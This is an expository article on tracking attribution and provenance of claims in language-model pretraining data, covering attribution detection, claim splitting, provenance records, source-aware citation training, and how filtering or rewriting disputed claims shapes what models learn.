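The annotators also sorted sources into seven types, according to whether the source had a direct connection to the event and whether it was a person. The middle column below applies the types to the drug example, and the last gives the F1 score of Gemma 2 9B, the best model overall:

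| Type of source | Possible source for "the drug halved deaths" | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active participant | The maker | 0.54 |
| Official | The regulator | 0.71 |
| Witness | A nurse who saw the patients recover | 0.57 |
| Direct evidence | The trial's patient records | 0.71 |
| Expert | A heart specialist with no part in the trial | 0.62 |
| Expert document | A published review of several trials | 0.68 |
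| News report | Another newspaper | 0.68 |

A developer could use these types to treat the maker's claims differently from an independent specialist's, but the models performed worst on active participants, the type that includes the maker.

The models did better at finding sources than at sorting them. Gemma 2 9B averaged an F1 of 0.73 over all 18 tags, and DeBERTa, with 184 million parameters to Gemma's 9 billion, averaged 0.69. But DeBERTa matched Gemma at finding sources (both 0.84) and was slightly ahead at finding claims that appeal to a source (0.86 against 0.85). The smaller model looks good enough for someone who only wants to know whether a claim has a source and what the source is, and it is far cheaper to run.

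People find the task hard too. On a shared sample of about 1,700 words, the two annotators had an overall kappa of 0.82, but only 0.70 for claims that appeal to a source and 0.67 for paraphrases. One annotator was an author of the paper, so people new to the task might agree less.

*FactAppeal* also leaves out some attributed claims on purpose. The annotators marked a sentence quoting Elon Musk as saying that a Starship will one day land on Mars as having no appeal, because the journalist was only reporting the remark. A developer who treated "no appeal" as "the author asserts this" would wrongly attribute Musk's prediction to the journalist. The annotations also don't link each source to its claim, so a program would have to pair them up in a sentence with two sources and two claims. And because the annotators worked on single sentences, a model trained on their labels doesn't learn to use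 attributions in the previous sentence.

### Losing the source when splitting a sentence

Many fact-checking programs first split text into *atomic claims*, short statements that someone can check separately. A developer might do the same before labelling a corpus. The danger is that "The maker said the drug halved deaths" comes out as "The drug halved deaths". The split has then removed the attribution before any program could detect it. (Rephrasing text can do the same damage.)

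A split can also keep the source for one claim and lose it for the next. Suppose the maker said "the drug halved deaths and patients had few side effects". A program that cuts at "and" may produce "The maker said the drug halved deaths" and "Patients had few side effects". *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a repair rule that cuts at this sort of point, where a conjunction joins two clauses with their own subjects.

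Common quality measures can miss the loss of attribution. Tran and colleagues measure the share of names, dates and figures in the original sentence that appear in at least one of the resulting claims. Suppose a firm called Cardia said its drug halved deaths, and a program split this into "Cardia made a statement" and "The drug halved deaths". The output would score 100% because it still contains the name, even though the second claim is no longer attributed to Cardia. Programs that split sentences into claims therefore need a separate rule for reporting verbs such as "said".

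Claimify, introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), prompts GPT-4o in three stages to drop sentences with nothing to check, resolve ambiguous wording, and split what remains into claims. The last prompt includes an instruction to keep the attribution when a sentence reports what a particular person or organization said. For example, the model must not extract "transparent communication is important" from "John highlights the importance of transparent communication".

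Attributing too much is also a mistake. If John highlights a project "which aims to double customer satisfaction", then under the prompt's rules, the aim counts as background from the writer, so it can be a separate claim without John's name.

Sometimes nobody can tell where an attribution ends. One test sentence began "According to CNN", praised solar power, and ended by saying that it could dominate the US electricity grid within 10 years. The forecast could be CNN's or the writer's. Claimify discards a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning, even if parts of it are clear. A fact-checker can reasonably skip such a sentence, but a developer labelling a corpus still has it in the data and should mark the source of the forecast as unclear.

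Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They counted a claim as *entailed* if it had to be true whenever the source text was true. "The drug halved deaths" fails this test if the source text only attributes that claim to the drug's maker. With GPT-4o as the grader, 99.0% of Claimify's claims passed, compared with 99.2%, 96.6% and 89.1% for three other methods. These figures cover every kind of distortion, so they don't measure how often claims kept their attributions. Chatbot answers may also contain fewer attributions than news.

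The model that prepared the evaluation's test lost one attribution itself. From a sentence about "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed", it extracted a plain statement about light. Metropolitansky and Larson counted this as an error because it turned one person's view into a general assertion. But "recognition", like "proved", implies that the writer also accepts the claim, whereas "Einstein's belief" would not. A program that restores lost attributions should therefore check the word that introduces each claim, or it will make some claims sound more doubtful than their writers intended.

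Two methods keep more of the original structure. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a model to list the relationships in a sentence, including attribution, before splitting it, and to keep any quotation it extracts connected to its speaker. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), the model copies out the words that support each claim, and a program drops the claim if it can't find those words in the document.

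A reviewer can use the copied words to find the original sentence and restore a missing source. But the copied words may also leave out the source. If a sentence attributes a claim to a drug's maker and the model copies only "the drug halved deaths", the program will find those words and keep the claim without the attribution.

### Errors in a billion sentences

Suppose a developer has 1 billion sentences, 15% of which contain an attributed claim, and a program that finds those sentences with 80% recall and 85% precision. These numbers are made up for illustration.

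| Quantity | Calculation | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed sentences | 15% of 1 billion | 150 million |
| Found by the program | 80% of 150 million | 120 million |
| Missed | 150 million − 120 million | 30 million |
| Flagged in total | 120 million ÷ 0.85 | about 141 million |
| Wrongly flagged | 141 million − 120 million | about 21 million |

The illustration isn't too pessimistic. The program has an F1 of about 0.82, slightly below the 0.85 that Gemma 2 9B scored for claims that appeal to a source, though the comparison is rough because *FactAppeal* scored words rather than sentences.

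If the developer labels every unflagged sentence as the author's own assertion, 30 million sentences that report someone else's claim will be mislabelled as the author's. The 21 million false alarms make plain statements look like claims attributed to someone else. Most programs give each sentence a score, so the developer can lower the cut-off to miss fewer attributions, but this produces more false alarms. The developer can also use two cut-offs and leave the sentences between them unlabelled, or send them to a larger model.

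### How to audit a sample

A program may not do as well on a web corpus as it did on news articles. To find out, people have to read a random sample of its results.

They need to sample the unflagged sentences as well as the flagged ones. Flagged sentences give an estimate of precision, but none of the missed attributions are among them. If the true share of errors is p and annotators read n sentences, the estimate will fall within about

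$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the truth 95% of the time. In the illustration, reading 400 flagged sentences would measure the precision of 85% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

Recall takes more work to estimate because only 30 million of the 859 million unflagged sentences, or 3.5%, are missed attributions. A sample of 400 unflagged sentences would contain about 14, which is consistent with 15 million to 45 million missed sentences, or a recall between 73% and 89%. A sample of 4,000 narrows the range for recall to 77–83%. The developer can save effort by sampling more heavily from unflagged sentences that contain a likely cue, such as "told" or "according to", and then weighting the results by the size of each group.

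Annotators should label the sample without seeing the program's answers, which might sway them. Metropolitansky and Larson did this when they checked GPT-4o's judgements on 80 claims. They disagreed with five, or 6%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%.

Practice helps as well. When the same team had three people mark which of 6,490 sentences contained factual claims, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. The annotators discussed their disagreements between rounds.

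For each sentence, the annotators should read the surrounding paragraph and check the claim, cue, source and commitment separately. A program that finds 95% of cues but often names the wrong source needs different fixes from one that misses the cues.

The developer should also report results for each type of document. Suppose 120 million of the attributed sentences come from newspapers, where the program's recall is 87.5%, and 30 million come from web forums, where it is 50%. Overall recall is 80%, but the forums account for half of the missed sentences. A developer who saw only the overall figure might spend months improving the program on newspapers.

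## Recording where a claim came from and teaching the model to name it

Once a program has found that a sentence attributes a claim to the drug's maker, the developer needs to keep that result with the text through the rest of data preparation. These records can later help the developer teach a model to name its sources, or trace a false answer to the documents it came from.

### Records for documents, sentences and claims

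The easiest record to make describes a whole document. It contains the document's web address, publisher and date, and an *identifier*, which is a code or title unique to that document. If a newspaper article reports a manufacturer's claim, this record identifies the newspaper but not the manufacturer.

A sentence record adds the positions of the source, cue and claim. In "The maker said the drug halved deaths", the source occupies characters 1 to 9, the cue 11 to 14, and the claim 16 to 37. These positions take little space, but they become wrong if someone deletes a word before them, so storing the words as well is safer.

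A claim record can link all the sentences that contain the same claim. Its format has to be able to hold a claim without vouching for it, which is harder than it sounds. RDF, a format for linked data from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), breaks information into *triples* of subject, predicate and object, such as "drug, halved, deaths". Traditionally, anyone who put a triple in an RDF file thereby asserted it. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a draft standard, lets people refer to a triple without asserting it. Its example is a file recording Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell, which leaves open whether Bob is right. The maker's claim would look like this:

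```
:claim1 rdf:reifies <<( :drug :halved :deaths )>> .
:claim1 :accordingTo :maker .
```

The first line names the claim and gives its content. The second attributes it to the maker, using a link from W3C's sample code. A developer who also wanted to assert the claim would add a third line, `:drug :halved :deaths .`, to the data. A program can then check for that line to tell whether the claim is asserted or only attributed.

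*Nanopublications* are small RDF records, mostly of scientific claims. According to Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents, each has three parts: an assertion, its provenance (how the assertion came about), and information about the record itself, such as its creator and date. Groth (2013) gives a minimal example in which the provenance part points to the assertion and identifies what it was derived from. Because the parts are separate, a developer can correct the provenance without changing the claim.

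A complete record for the newspaper's sentence could follow the same layout:

| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Claim | The maker claims that the drug halved deaths |
| | Author commitment to "the drug halved deaths" | Unknown |
| | Evidential status of "the drug halved deaths" | Disputed on 1 April 2024 (link to the shared entry) |
| Provenance | Original words | "The maker said the drug halved deaths" |
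| | Positions | Source 1–9, cue 11–14, claim 16–37 |
| | Document source | The newspaper's web address and article identifier |
| | Published | 12 March 2024 |
| | Earlier source | The maker's press release, January 2024 |
| | Other copies | Addresses and dates of three reprints |
| Record information | Labelled by | Attribution program, version 2; checked by annotator 7 |
| | Labelled on | 1 April 2024 |

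The first field says that the maker made the claim, so whoever publishes the record vouches only that the claim was made. The provenance part can list more than one origin, according to *Setting publication info and provenance*, nanopub's guide to software for writing these records. To link this record to the regulator's objection, the developer also needs a standard term for "disputes", which Schema.org's vocabulary lacks. Knowledge Pixels' *Nanoarguments* proposes a shared vocabulary for recording who supports or disputes what.

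Claim records on this scale are expensive to produce, and they contain every mistake made by the program that found the attributions. A developer might reasonably keep document records for the whole corpus and claim records only for subjects where mistakes do the most harm, such as medicine.

### How preparation loses the records

Information about a text's source can first be lost when a program extracts the text. Web pages often show the publisher, author and date in a header or footer, which extraction programs tend to discard along with the menus and advertisements. Titles can be missing too. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a collection of scientific papers that came without titles, so they had to look up the titles using the papers' registration numbers. For web pages with missing or poor titles, they had a language model write new ones. An invented title can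 identify a document within the corpus, but nobody can use it to find the original page, so the developer should also keep the page's address.

Developers also remove near-identical documents. MinHash, a common program for this, estimates the *Jaccard similarity* of two documents, which is the number of short word sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), for example, used a threshold of 0.85. Suppose two newspapers print the same 500-word agency story, but one editor cuts "The maker said" and leaves "The drug halved deaths". If the program compares five-word sequences, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.98, so it would keep only one, possibly the one without the attribution.

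Removing duplicates can also hide who published a text first. If forty websites copied the maker's press release and the program keeps only a local newspaper's copy, the document record will name the newspaper but not the maker. A developer can avoid this by merging the records whenever the program deletes a copy, so that the surviving text lists all forty addresses and dates.

Splitting a long document can also separate most of its text from the identifier that names its source. The web pages that Huang and colleagues used average 4,852 tokens, according to their 2025 preprint. A page of that length splits into seven pieces of up to 768 tokens, and an identifier at the end of the page would stay with only the last piece. In the basic version of their method, Huang and colleagues put the title at the end of every piece.

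Finally, training programs often pack several documents into one sequence to make full use of the hardware. A mechanism called *attention* normally lets the model use all earlier tokens in the sequence to predict the next one. If the regulator's review follows the maker's press release, the model may learn to predict the regulator's identifier partly from the maker's text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, found in early experiments that attention between documents "severely hurts attribution", so they blocked it in all later experiments.

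### Source-aware training

A record in a database doesn't help a model to name its sources unless the model learns something from it. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a model could answer a question and then give the identifier of the training document that contained the answer. They used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They generated 100,000 documents about invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, such as where they worked or studied, and each fact appeared in only one document. The identifier combined the first three letters of the people's last names, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston became "bro-goo-aus-joh".
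2. They inserted the identifiers into the documents and continued TinyLlama's pretraining on the result. In different runs, the identifier came at the start of the document, at the end, or after every sentence.
3. They finetuned the model on questions about half of the documents. Each example had a question, the answer and the identifier. (Finetuning on requests with good responses is called *instruction tuning*.)
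4. They tested the model on 20,000 questions about the other half. The model had trained on those documents and their identifiers, but had never seen a question about them.

The fourth step shows whether the model learned a general skill. If the model could cite only the documents from the third step, a developer would have to write questions about every document in the corpus.

The position of the identifier mattered a great deal. With one identifier at the start or end of each document, the model cited the second half of the documents poorly, even though it could answer many of the questions. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to individual facts. With an identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those, so it got both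 right for about 42% of questions. The program let the model choose only among existing identifiers, so every wrong citation was to a real document.

Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A compromise was to put the identifier once, at the end of the document, and teach the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. This did less damage to the model but made its answers longer.

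The model also needed to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. When the team instead copied facts into other documents chosen at random, the model's answers improved but its citations did not. Copies of a press release on many websites could similarly teach a model a claim but not where it came from.

Last names in the identifiers might have made the task too easy. When Khalifa and colleagues replaced them with random eight-digit numbers, the share of correct citations fell from 47.3% to 39.8%, so the names helped, but most of the ability remained. They also compared questions about different people with the same last name and found that the model's ten most likely identifiers for each question hardly overlapped.

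These documents were much simpler than web text. Every sentence followed a template, and none reported another person's claim. Khalifa and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and suggest that developers could save money by applying the method only to sources they know are reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would help a model cite good sources, but would leave out the press releases whose origin a developer most needs to track.

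### Cite Pretrain: citing real documents

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to a corpus of about 392 million tokens, most of it real text, and used titles as identifiers. Their preprint gives this breakdown:

| Documents | Number | Tokens | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 30,025 | 110.6 million | ASQA: factual questions with long answers |
| Scientific papers | 22,743 | 114.0 million | SciQAG: short questions about papers |
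| Web pages | 32,124 | 155.9 million | ELI5: open questions from Reddit |
| Fictional documents | 7,182 | 8.9 million | RepliQA: short questions about those documents |
| Other | 7,593 | 2.2 million | None |

The "other" documents need a record of their origin. Some answers to the training questions contained claims that no web page in the collection supported, so the team had GPT-4o write pages that did. This kept the model being trained from learning to cite documents that don't support its answers. But unless the corpus records that GPT-4o wrote these pages, a later user could mistake them for independent evidence.

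In the basic method, *passive indexing*, the model trains on documents with their titles attached. Huang and colleagues' own method, *active indexing*, adds machine-written questions and answers of two kinds:

- From a title to its facts. A language model picks up to ten people, places or other topics in a document and writes questions that mention the title. For the drug example, it might ask, "According to *Maker Announces Trial Results*, what did the drug do?"
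- From facts to their titles. A language model receives passages from two to four related documents, and writes a question that requires more than one of them. Its answer gives a title after every factual claim.

The second kind of answer could preserve the dispute over the drug by citing the press release for the maker's result and the regulator's review for the objection. But the language model is prompted to combine or reconcile the passages, so it might merge the two conflicting claims into one.

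These additions came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus. After training on both, the model was instruction-tuned on questions whose answers included citations. As in Khalifa and colleagues' tests, it could then cite only titles in the corpus.

The main measure is citation precision, the share of citations that are correct. For the long answers, another model judged whether each cited document supported the claim before it. For the short answers, the citation had to match the one expected document. The table gives the results in percent:

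| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction tuning only | Qwen 2.5 7B, passive indexing | Qwen 2.5 7B, active indexing | Qwen 2.5 14B, active indexing | Llama 3.1 8B, active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| ELI5 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| SciQAG | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| RepliQA | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 36.2 |

Active indexing raised precision on every test and also improved two smaller models with 3 billion parameters each. GPT-4.1, which had no such training and could write any title, scored 23.0% on ASQA and zero on ELI5 and SciQAG. Scores on ASQA start higher because models have already learned many Wikipedia titles, which are often just the name of the subject.

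A further experiment with RepliQA alone shows why attaching titles helps so little. A model trained repeatedly on the documents with their titles could name the title 74.6% of the time when its prompt included the full document, but only 6.0% of the time when it had just a question and its own answer. Active indexing raised these figures to 95.2% and 54.2%. Paraphrasing the facts without adding questions that used the titles also fell short. The model seems to need practice in citing as well as many versions of each fact.

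On the RepliQA questions whose wording gave the least help, 40% of the model's citations were still correct, even though hundreds of other titles typically resembled the question and answer more closely than the right title did. So the model also wasn't only guessing from the titles.

Even so, the best score in the table means that about 59% of citations were wrong. The short-answer tests are slightly too strict, but that explains only a small share of the errors. In a check of one model, 7% of its RepliQA examples cited a document that supported the answer but wasn't the expected one.

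Huang and colleagues describe several kinds of false citation. One model gave a reasonable explanation of why online communities decline as they grow, but repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada. Another answer, about Boston's efforts to widen internet access, cited a document on smart-city infrastructure whose title fitted the subject but whose text didn't support the claim. A third answer gave the right date for a basketball game in Copenhagen but cited Wikipedia's article on the city, which doesn't mention the game. All these titles belong to real documents in the corpus, so a reader who checks only that the source exists will miss these errors.

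Citing the right document doesn't guarantee a right answer. In the same check of one model's RepliQA examples, 6.2% had a correct citation and an incorrect answer. The machine-written training data can contain such errors too. Huang and colleagues print a sample in which a generated answer says that episodes of *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s and attributes this claim to a document on the director Jack Arnold. The series began in 1971. Training on that example would teach a model a false claim together with a source for it.

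The extra training also takes much more processor time. The longest run for the 7-billion-parameter model took 320 hours, compared with 43 for passive indexing. Training on a narrow set of documents harmed the model's general ability too. After active indexing on RepliQA alone, its *perplexity* on Wikipedia (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) rose from 6.7 to 26.5. But plain training on the same documents without titles raised it to 32.2, so the titles were not the main cause.

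For many products, a search engine will work better than citing from memory. A model that read documents supplied by a good search program answered 62.2% of the RepliQA questions correctly, but 19.8% when the search program was poor. The model that cited from memory answered 31.9% correctly. Citing from memory therefore looks most useful as a backup, or for a developer who wants to know more about what a model learned in training.

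### Checking from outside the model

A developer may also want to trace the answers of a model that never learned to cite. One way is to search for a source after the model has answered, which *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) calls provenance-inferring attribution. Measuring how well this works requires knowing which document the right answer came from, and this is usually unknown for ordinary web text.

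Li and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They had three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, removed near-duplicates and articles whose titles seemed to match something real, and kept 3,537. They continued the pretraining of nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and several variants of each article. If one of these models later correctly answered a question about an invented person, it had most likely learned the answer from those texts.

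Some variants restated the facts in new words or placed them in a different context, and these counted as correct sources. Others, called *anti-documents*, kept the subject and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. In the drug example, an anti-document might describe the same drug and trial without mentioning deaths. A program that only looks for similar text would rank it highly.

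Li and colleagues trained their own ranking program to avoid this mistake. It gives each pair of an answer *r* and a document *D* a score *s*, and training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(r,D^+)}}{e^{s(r,D^+)} + \sum_{D^-} e^{s(r,D^-)}}$$

where $D^+$ is a correct source and the $D^-$ are wrong ones, including anti-documents. If the correct source competes with a single anti-document and both get the same score, the loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the correct source scores three points higher, the loss falls to 0.05. The program trained on answers about 80% of the articles, and the team tested it on the remaining 20%.

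They asked the questions in five ways. The results give the percentage of answers for which a correct source was among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models:

| Form of the question | Best of eleven text-search methods | Trained ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced according to a key | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
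| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The comparison favours the text-search methods, because Li and colleagues chose the best of the eleven for each model and question format. A second method, which combined text search with the model's internal activity, averaged 42.3%. MinHash, which works well for finding copies, almost never found the right article for the two largest models, because a short answer shares few word sequences with any document.

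Even the trained program leaves the source out of its top ten documents for almost half the answers, and for more than four in five answers to indirect questions. The developer also needs all the candidate documents and enough answers with known sources to train the program. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused the answer.

### The document that taught the model, the document that supports the answer, and the speaker

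Suppose a model says that the drug halved deaths, and a user asks where that came from. The user could mean three different things:

| What the user wants | How to find out | Answer in the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| The document that taught the model | Remove it, train again, and see whether the answer changes | Perhaps forty copies of the press release, none of which mattered alone |
| A document that supports the answer | Read it and check that the answer follows | The independent trial of March 2026, even if the model never trained on it |
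| The person or body who made the claim | Find the named source, or the publisher if the text names nobody | The maker |

The experiments with invented facts don't separate the document that supports an answer from the document that taught it to the model. In Khalifa and colleagues' documents, each fact appeared in one place, so the same document did both. Li and colleagues accepted any correct variant of an article, so their results don't show which variant had the most effect on the model.

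Huang and colleagues cite evidence that, in a real corpus, the training examples with the most influence on an answer need not be the ones that state the fact, though the match improves with larger models and corpora. They argue that active indexing aligns the two, because the model learns each fact alongside the title of the document that states it. This argument is weaker for facts that the model already knew. On ASQA, a fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct before it had trained on any of the indexed documents, so a correct citation there doesn't show that the model learned anything from the indexed copy.

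The speaker is easier to overlook. The newspaper reported the maker's claim that the drug halved deaths, but a test that compares only titles would give full marks to a model that stated the claim as fact and cited the newspaper. The user might then trust the claim more because it came with a real source.

None of these three studies measures whether a model names the person who made a claim. A developer could try to teach this with active indexing, by generating questions from claim records instead of whole documents. The training answer to "Who says the drug halved deaths?" would be "The maker, according to the newspaper's article of 12 March 2024", followed by the article's title.

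## Removing or rewriting disputed text

With claim records, a developer can count how many documents assert the maker's claim, how many attribute it to someone and how many deny it, then remove some of these documents or change their wording. Developers already do both to web text, but mostly for other reasons. For example, *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) started with 248.4 billion web pages and kept 23.6 billion. Most of the discarded pages were duplicates or not in English, but quality filters also removed about a third of the pages that reached them.

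### What current filters score

A quality filter typically scores each document and drops those below a threshold. These are some common ones:

| Filter | What gives a document a high score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational value, learned from ratings by Llama 3 70B |
| DCLM-baseline | Similarity to examples of instructions and to simple explanations on Reddit |
| Nemotron-CC | A combination of several quality scores |
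| Perplexity filters | Text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicts well |

A clear, confident explanation of how the drug halved deaths could do well on all of these even if the drug doesn't work. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that fluent nonsense passes a perplexity filter.

Some newer public collections come with more detailed labels. Essential-Web has 12 labels for each page, including its subject, type and depth of reasoning. The label closest to reliability is "technical correctness", which runs from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". A model with 0.5 billion parameters assigned these labels from the text of each page. It may detect a wrong formula, but it can't detect from a well-written trial report that the regulator later objected. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents to see whether language models were reasonable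 annotators, but this check didn't include technical correctness.

Idahl and colleagues have published labels for 18 properties of more than three billion documents. One property is commercial bias, which might identify a manufacturer's press release but would probably miss a newspaper article that repeats its claims as fact. None of the 18 properties covers attribution or how well the evidence supports a document's claims. Other collections label different properties (DataMan uses 14 quality criteria), so one of them may come closer to covering these.

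Computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to adding an attribution field. Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours, though they used 3,936 graphics processors. A reliability field is harder to add, because it depends on evidence outside the document.

Filters that ignore reliability can still change which side of a dispute appears in a model's training data. Hojel and colleagues' filter for medical text keeps academic papers and encyclopedia-style articles with high technical correctness. It excludes news articles, personal blogs, comment sections and organizations' own news. In the drug example, it might keep the maker's trial report, which appeared in a journal, and drop the regulator's objection if that appeared only on the regulator's news page.

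### How a filter can make a disputed claim look settled

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents on whether a drug halved deaths, of which 700 assert that it did, 200 attribute the claim to the drug's maker and 100 deny it. A developer who wants to avoid teaching a model disputed claims drops every document with wording that signals a dispute, such as "claimed", "according to the maker" or "the regulator disputes". This removes the 300 documents that attribute or deny the claim and leaves all 700 that assert it.

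The mistake is to judge the claim by the wording of each document. The claim is equally disputed in all 1,000, but only the more careful authors mention it. A filter that used the claim's shared entry for evidential status would find all 1,000, and the developer could then choose among several treatments:

| Treatment | Assert | Attribute | Deny | Share that assert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | 700 | 200 | 100 | 70% |
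| Drop documents whose wording shows a dispute | 700 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, with a filter that misses 20% of those documents and wrongly drops 5% of assertions | 665 | 40 | 20 | 92% |
| Drop every document on the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Merge copies, if 600 of the assertions are one press release | 101 | 200 | 100 | 25% |
| Rewrite assertions as attributions | 0 | 900 | 100 | 0% |

An imperfect filter does almost as much harm as a perfect one. Merging copies does the most good for the least effort in this example, because it lowers the share of documents that assert the claim, and nobody has to judge the claim itself. But it helps only if most of the repeated documents assert the claim, and a program that compares wording will miss press releases that journalists have rewritten.

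### Models tend to follow frequency

The shares in the table matter because the words and claims that appear together most often strongly influence language models. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and a public training corpus. They counted how often the subject of a question appeared in the same document as each possible answer. When the model had to name the owner of Bell Labs, it gave Google, which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents. Nokia, the answer they counted as correct, appeared with Bell Labs in 1,744.

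In 38% of the model's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one. The share rose to 95% when the right answer rarely appeared with the subject, but a high figure is expected there because almost any wrong answer would be more frequent. Counts like these also can't show that frequency caused the errors.

More recent experiments changed the frequencies directly. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on 4,000 sentences, 40 about each person, and varied how often a cue appeared with a wrong candidate instead of the right one. More exposure to the wrong pairing increased the models' preference for the wrong answer in all nine combinations of model and random seed.

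Krestnikov's small models also followed a modest majority. When 60% of the solutions used one consistent false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. Varied errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. Krestnikov also replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals, so models can also learn consistent errors from ordinary prose.

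*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) includes a test similar to the condition in the 100% row of the table. The researchers removed the true statements about each target fact and added 800 false ones. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then gave the false answer to all 55 test prompts, including 11 that contained the truth. Yet the larger model rejected all 11 false statements it had to judge and chose the truth in nine of 11 multiple-choice questions.

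The larger model had probably learned the truth in its original pretraining. A model trained from scratch on the filtered drug corpus would not have that knowledge. The researchers also changed several parts of the training at once, so we can't tell how much harm came from removing the true statements and how much from adding false ones.

Keeping denials may also help less than expected, because a denial repeats the claim and so makes it more frequent in the data. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models are biased towards learning which words occur together instead of the facts that connect them. "The regulator disputes that the drug halved deaths" puts "drug" next to "halved deaths", just as the maker's press release does. In a model that learned only this pairing, the denial would reinforce the claim.

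### Side effects of filtering

If frequent claims have too much influence, a developer might try removing some of them. Kang and Choi finetuned GPT-J on sets of facts after removing up to half of each set, starting with the facts whose subject and answer appeared together most often. Compared with random removal, this helped the model learn the rare facts that remained but made it worse on frequent ones. It made little difference on facts the model had not seen in finetuning, so removing common facts didn't reduce the model's reliance on frequency in general.

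Filters can also remove more text about some people than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web pages and recorded whose names the filters removed. All five filters for harmful text removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women than of Western men. With one classifier, the shares were 0.9% and 0.3%. The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A second classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the first.

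The other two were quality filters, and they did poorly at removing harmful text. One, which favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, removed about 15% of sentences but left more than 90% of those the harm filters had flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is not a proxy for safety. Quality may be no better a proxy for truth, although they didn't test this.

A filter for disputed text would probably do the most damage in subjects where good writers often attribute claims. For example, a filter that removed text containing the word "alleged" would delete a careful court report saying the prosecution alleged a crime, but keep a careless blog post saying the defendant committed it.

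### Rewriting the claim

Rewriting lets a developer keep the document. The claim in the drug example could end up in any of these forms:

| Change | New sentence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Put the attribution inside the sentence | The maker said the drug halved deaths. | The developer names the wrong source |
| Add counter-evidence | The maker said the drug halved deaths, but in February 2024 the regulator objected to the analysis. | The dispute moves on |
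| Restate a report as fact | The drug halved deaths. | The text now asserts a disputed claim |

To add an attribution, the developer has to know where the claim came from. If a newspaper printed the claim as its own, the claim record may show that it came from a press release, which the developer can name as the source. If it doesn't, it is more accurate to attribute the claim to the newspaper, as in "A newspaper reported in March 2024 that the drug halved deaths". Either change makes the newspaper look more careful than it was, so the developer should keep the original wording in the record.

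Counter-evidence needs a date, because the regulator later withdraws its objection. Even with dates, 700 documents that mention only the objection would give a model an outdated picture, so the developer would have to rewrite the originals again. The new evidence should go in the same sentence as the claim, because putting warnings around unchanged text also has problems.

Rewriting also leaves "drug" and "halved deaths" together in the text. A developer could vary the wording and write some sentences as "Whether the drug reduces deaths is in dispute". This seems sensible given the evidence on frequency, but none of the experiments above tested it.

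Rewriting a reported claim as fact by removing a phrase such as "The maker said" is an error while the claim is disputed. Once the claim is established, the edit is correct, because keeping the attribution would create false doubt.

A developer can also cut a single claim and keep the rest of the document. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a similar process for finetuning data, which filters incorrect claims out of each document and merges the rest. The paper found that a model's internal beliefs can improve factuality, but those beliefs would be a poor filter for the drug claim if the model had already learned it from 700 assertions. Cutting claims can also damage the text around them. If a program deletes "The drug halved deaths" and leaves "The regulator disputes this", nobody can tell what the regulator disputes.

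### Hedges lost in rephrasing

Developers also use language models to rephrase whole documents for pretraining, usually to make the text clearer. This could unintentionally change what the text claims. For example, "In this trial, the drug may have halved deaths among men over 60" could become "The drug halves deaths", which omits the hedge, the trial and the group of patients.

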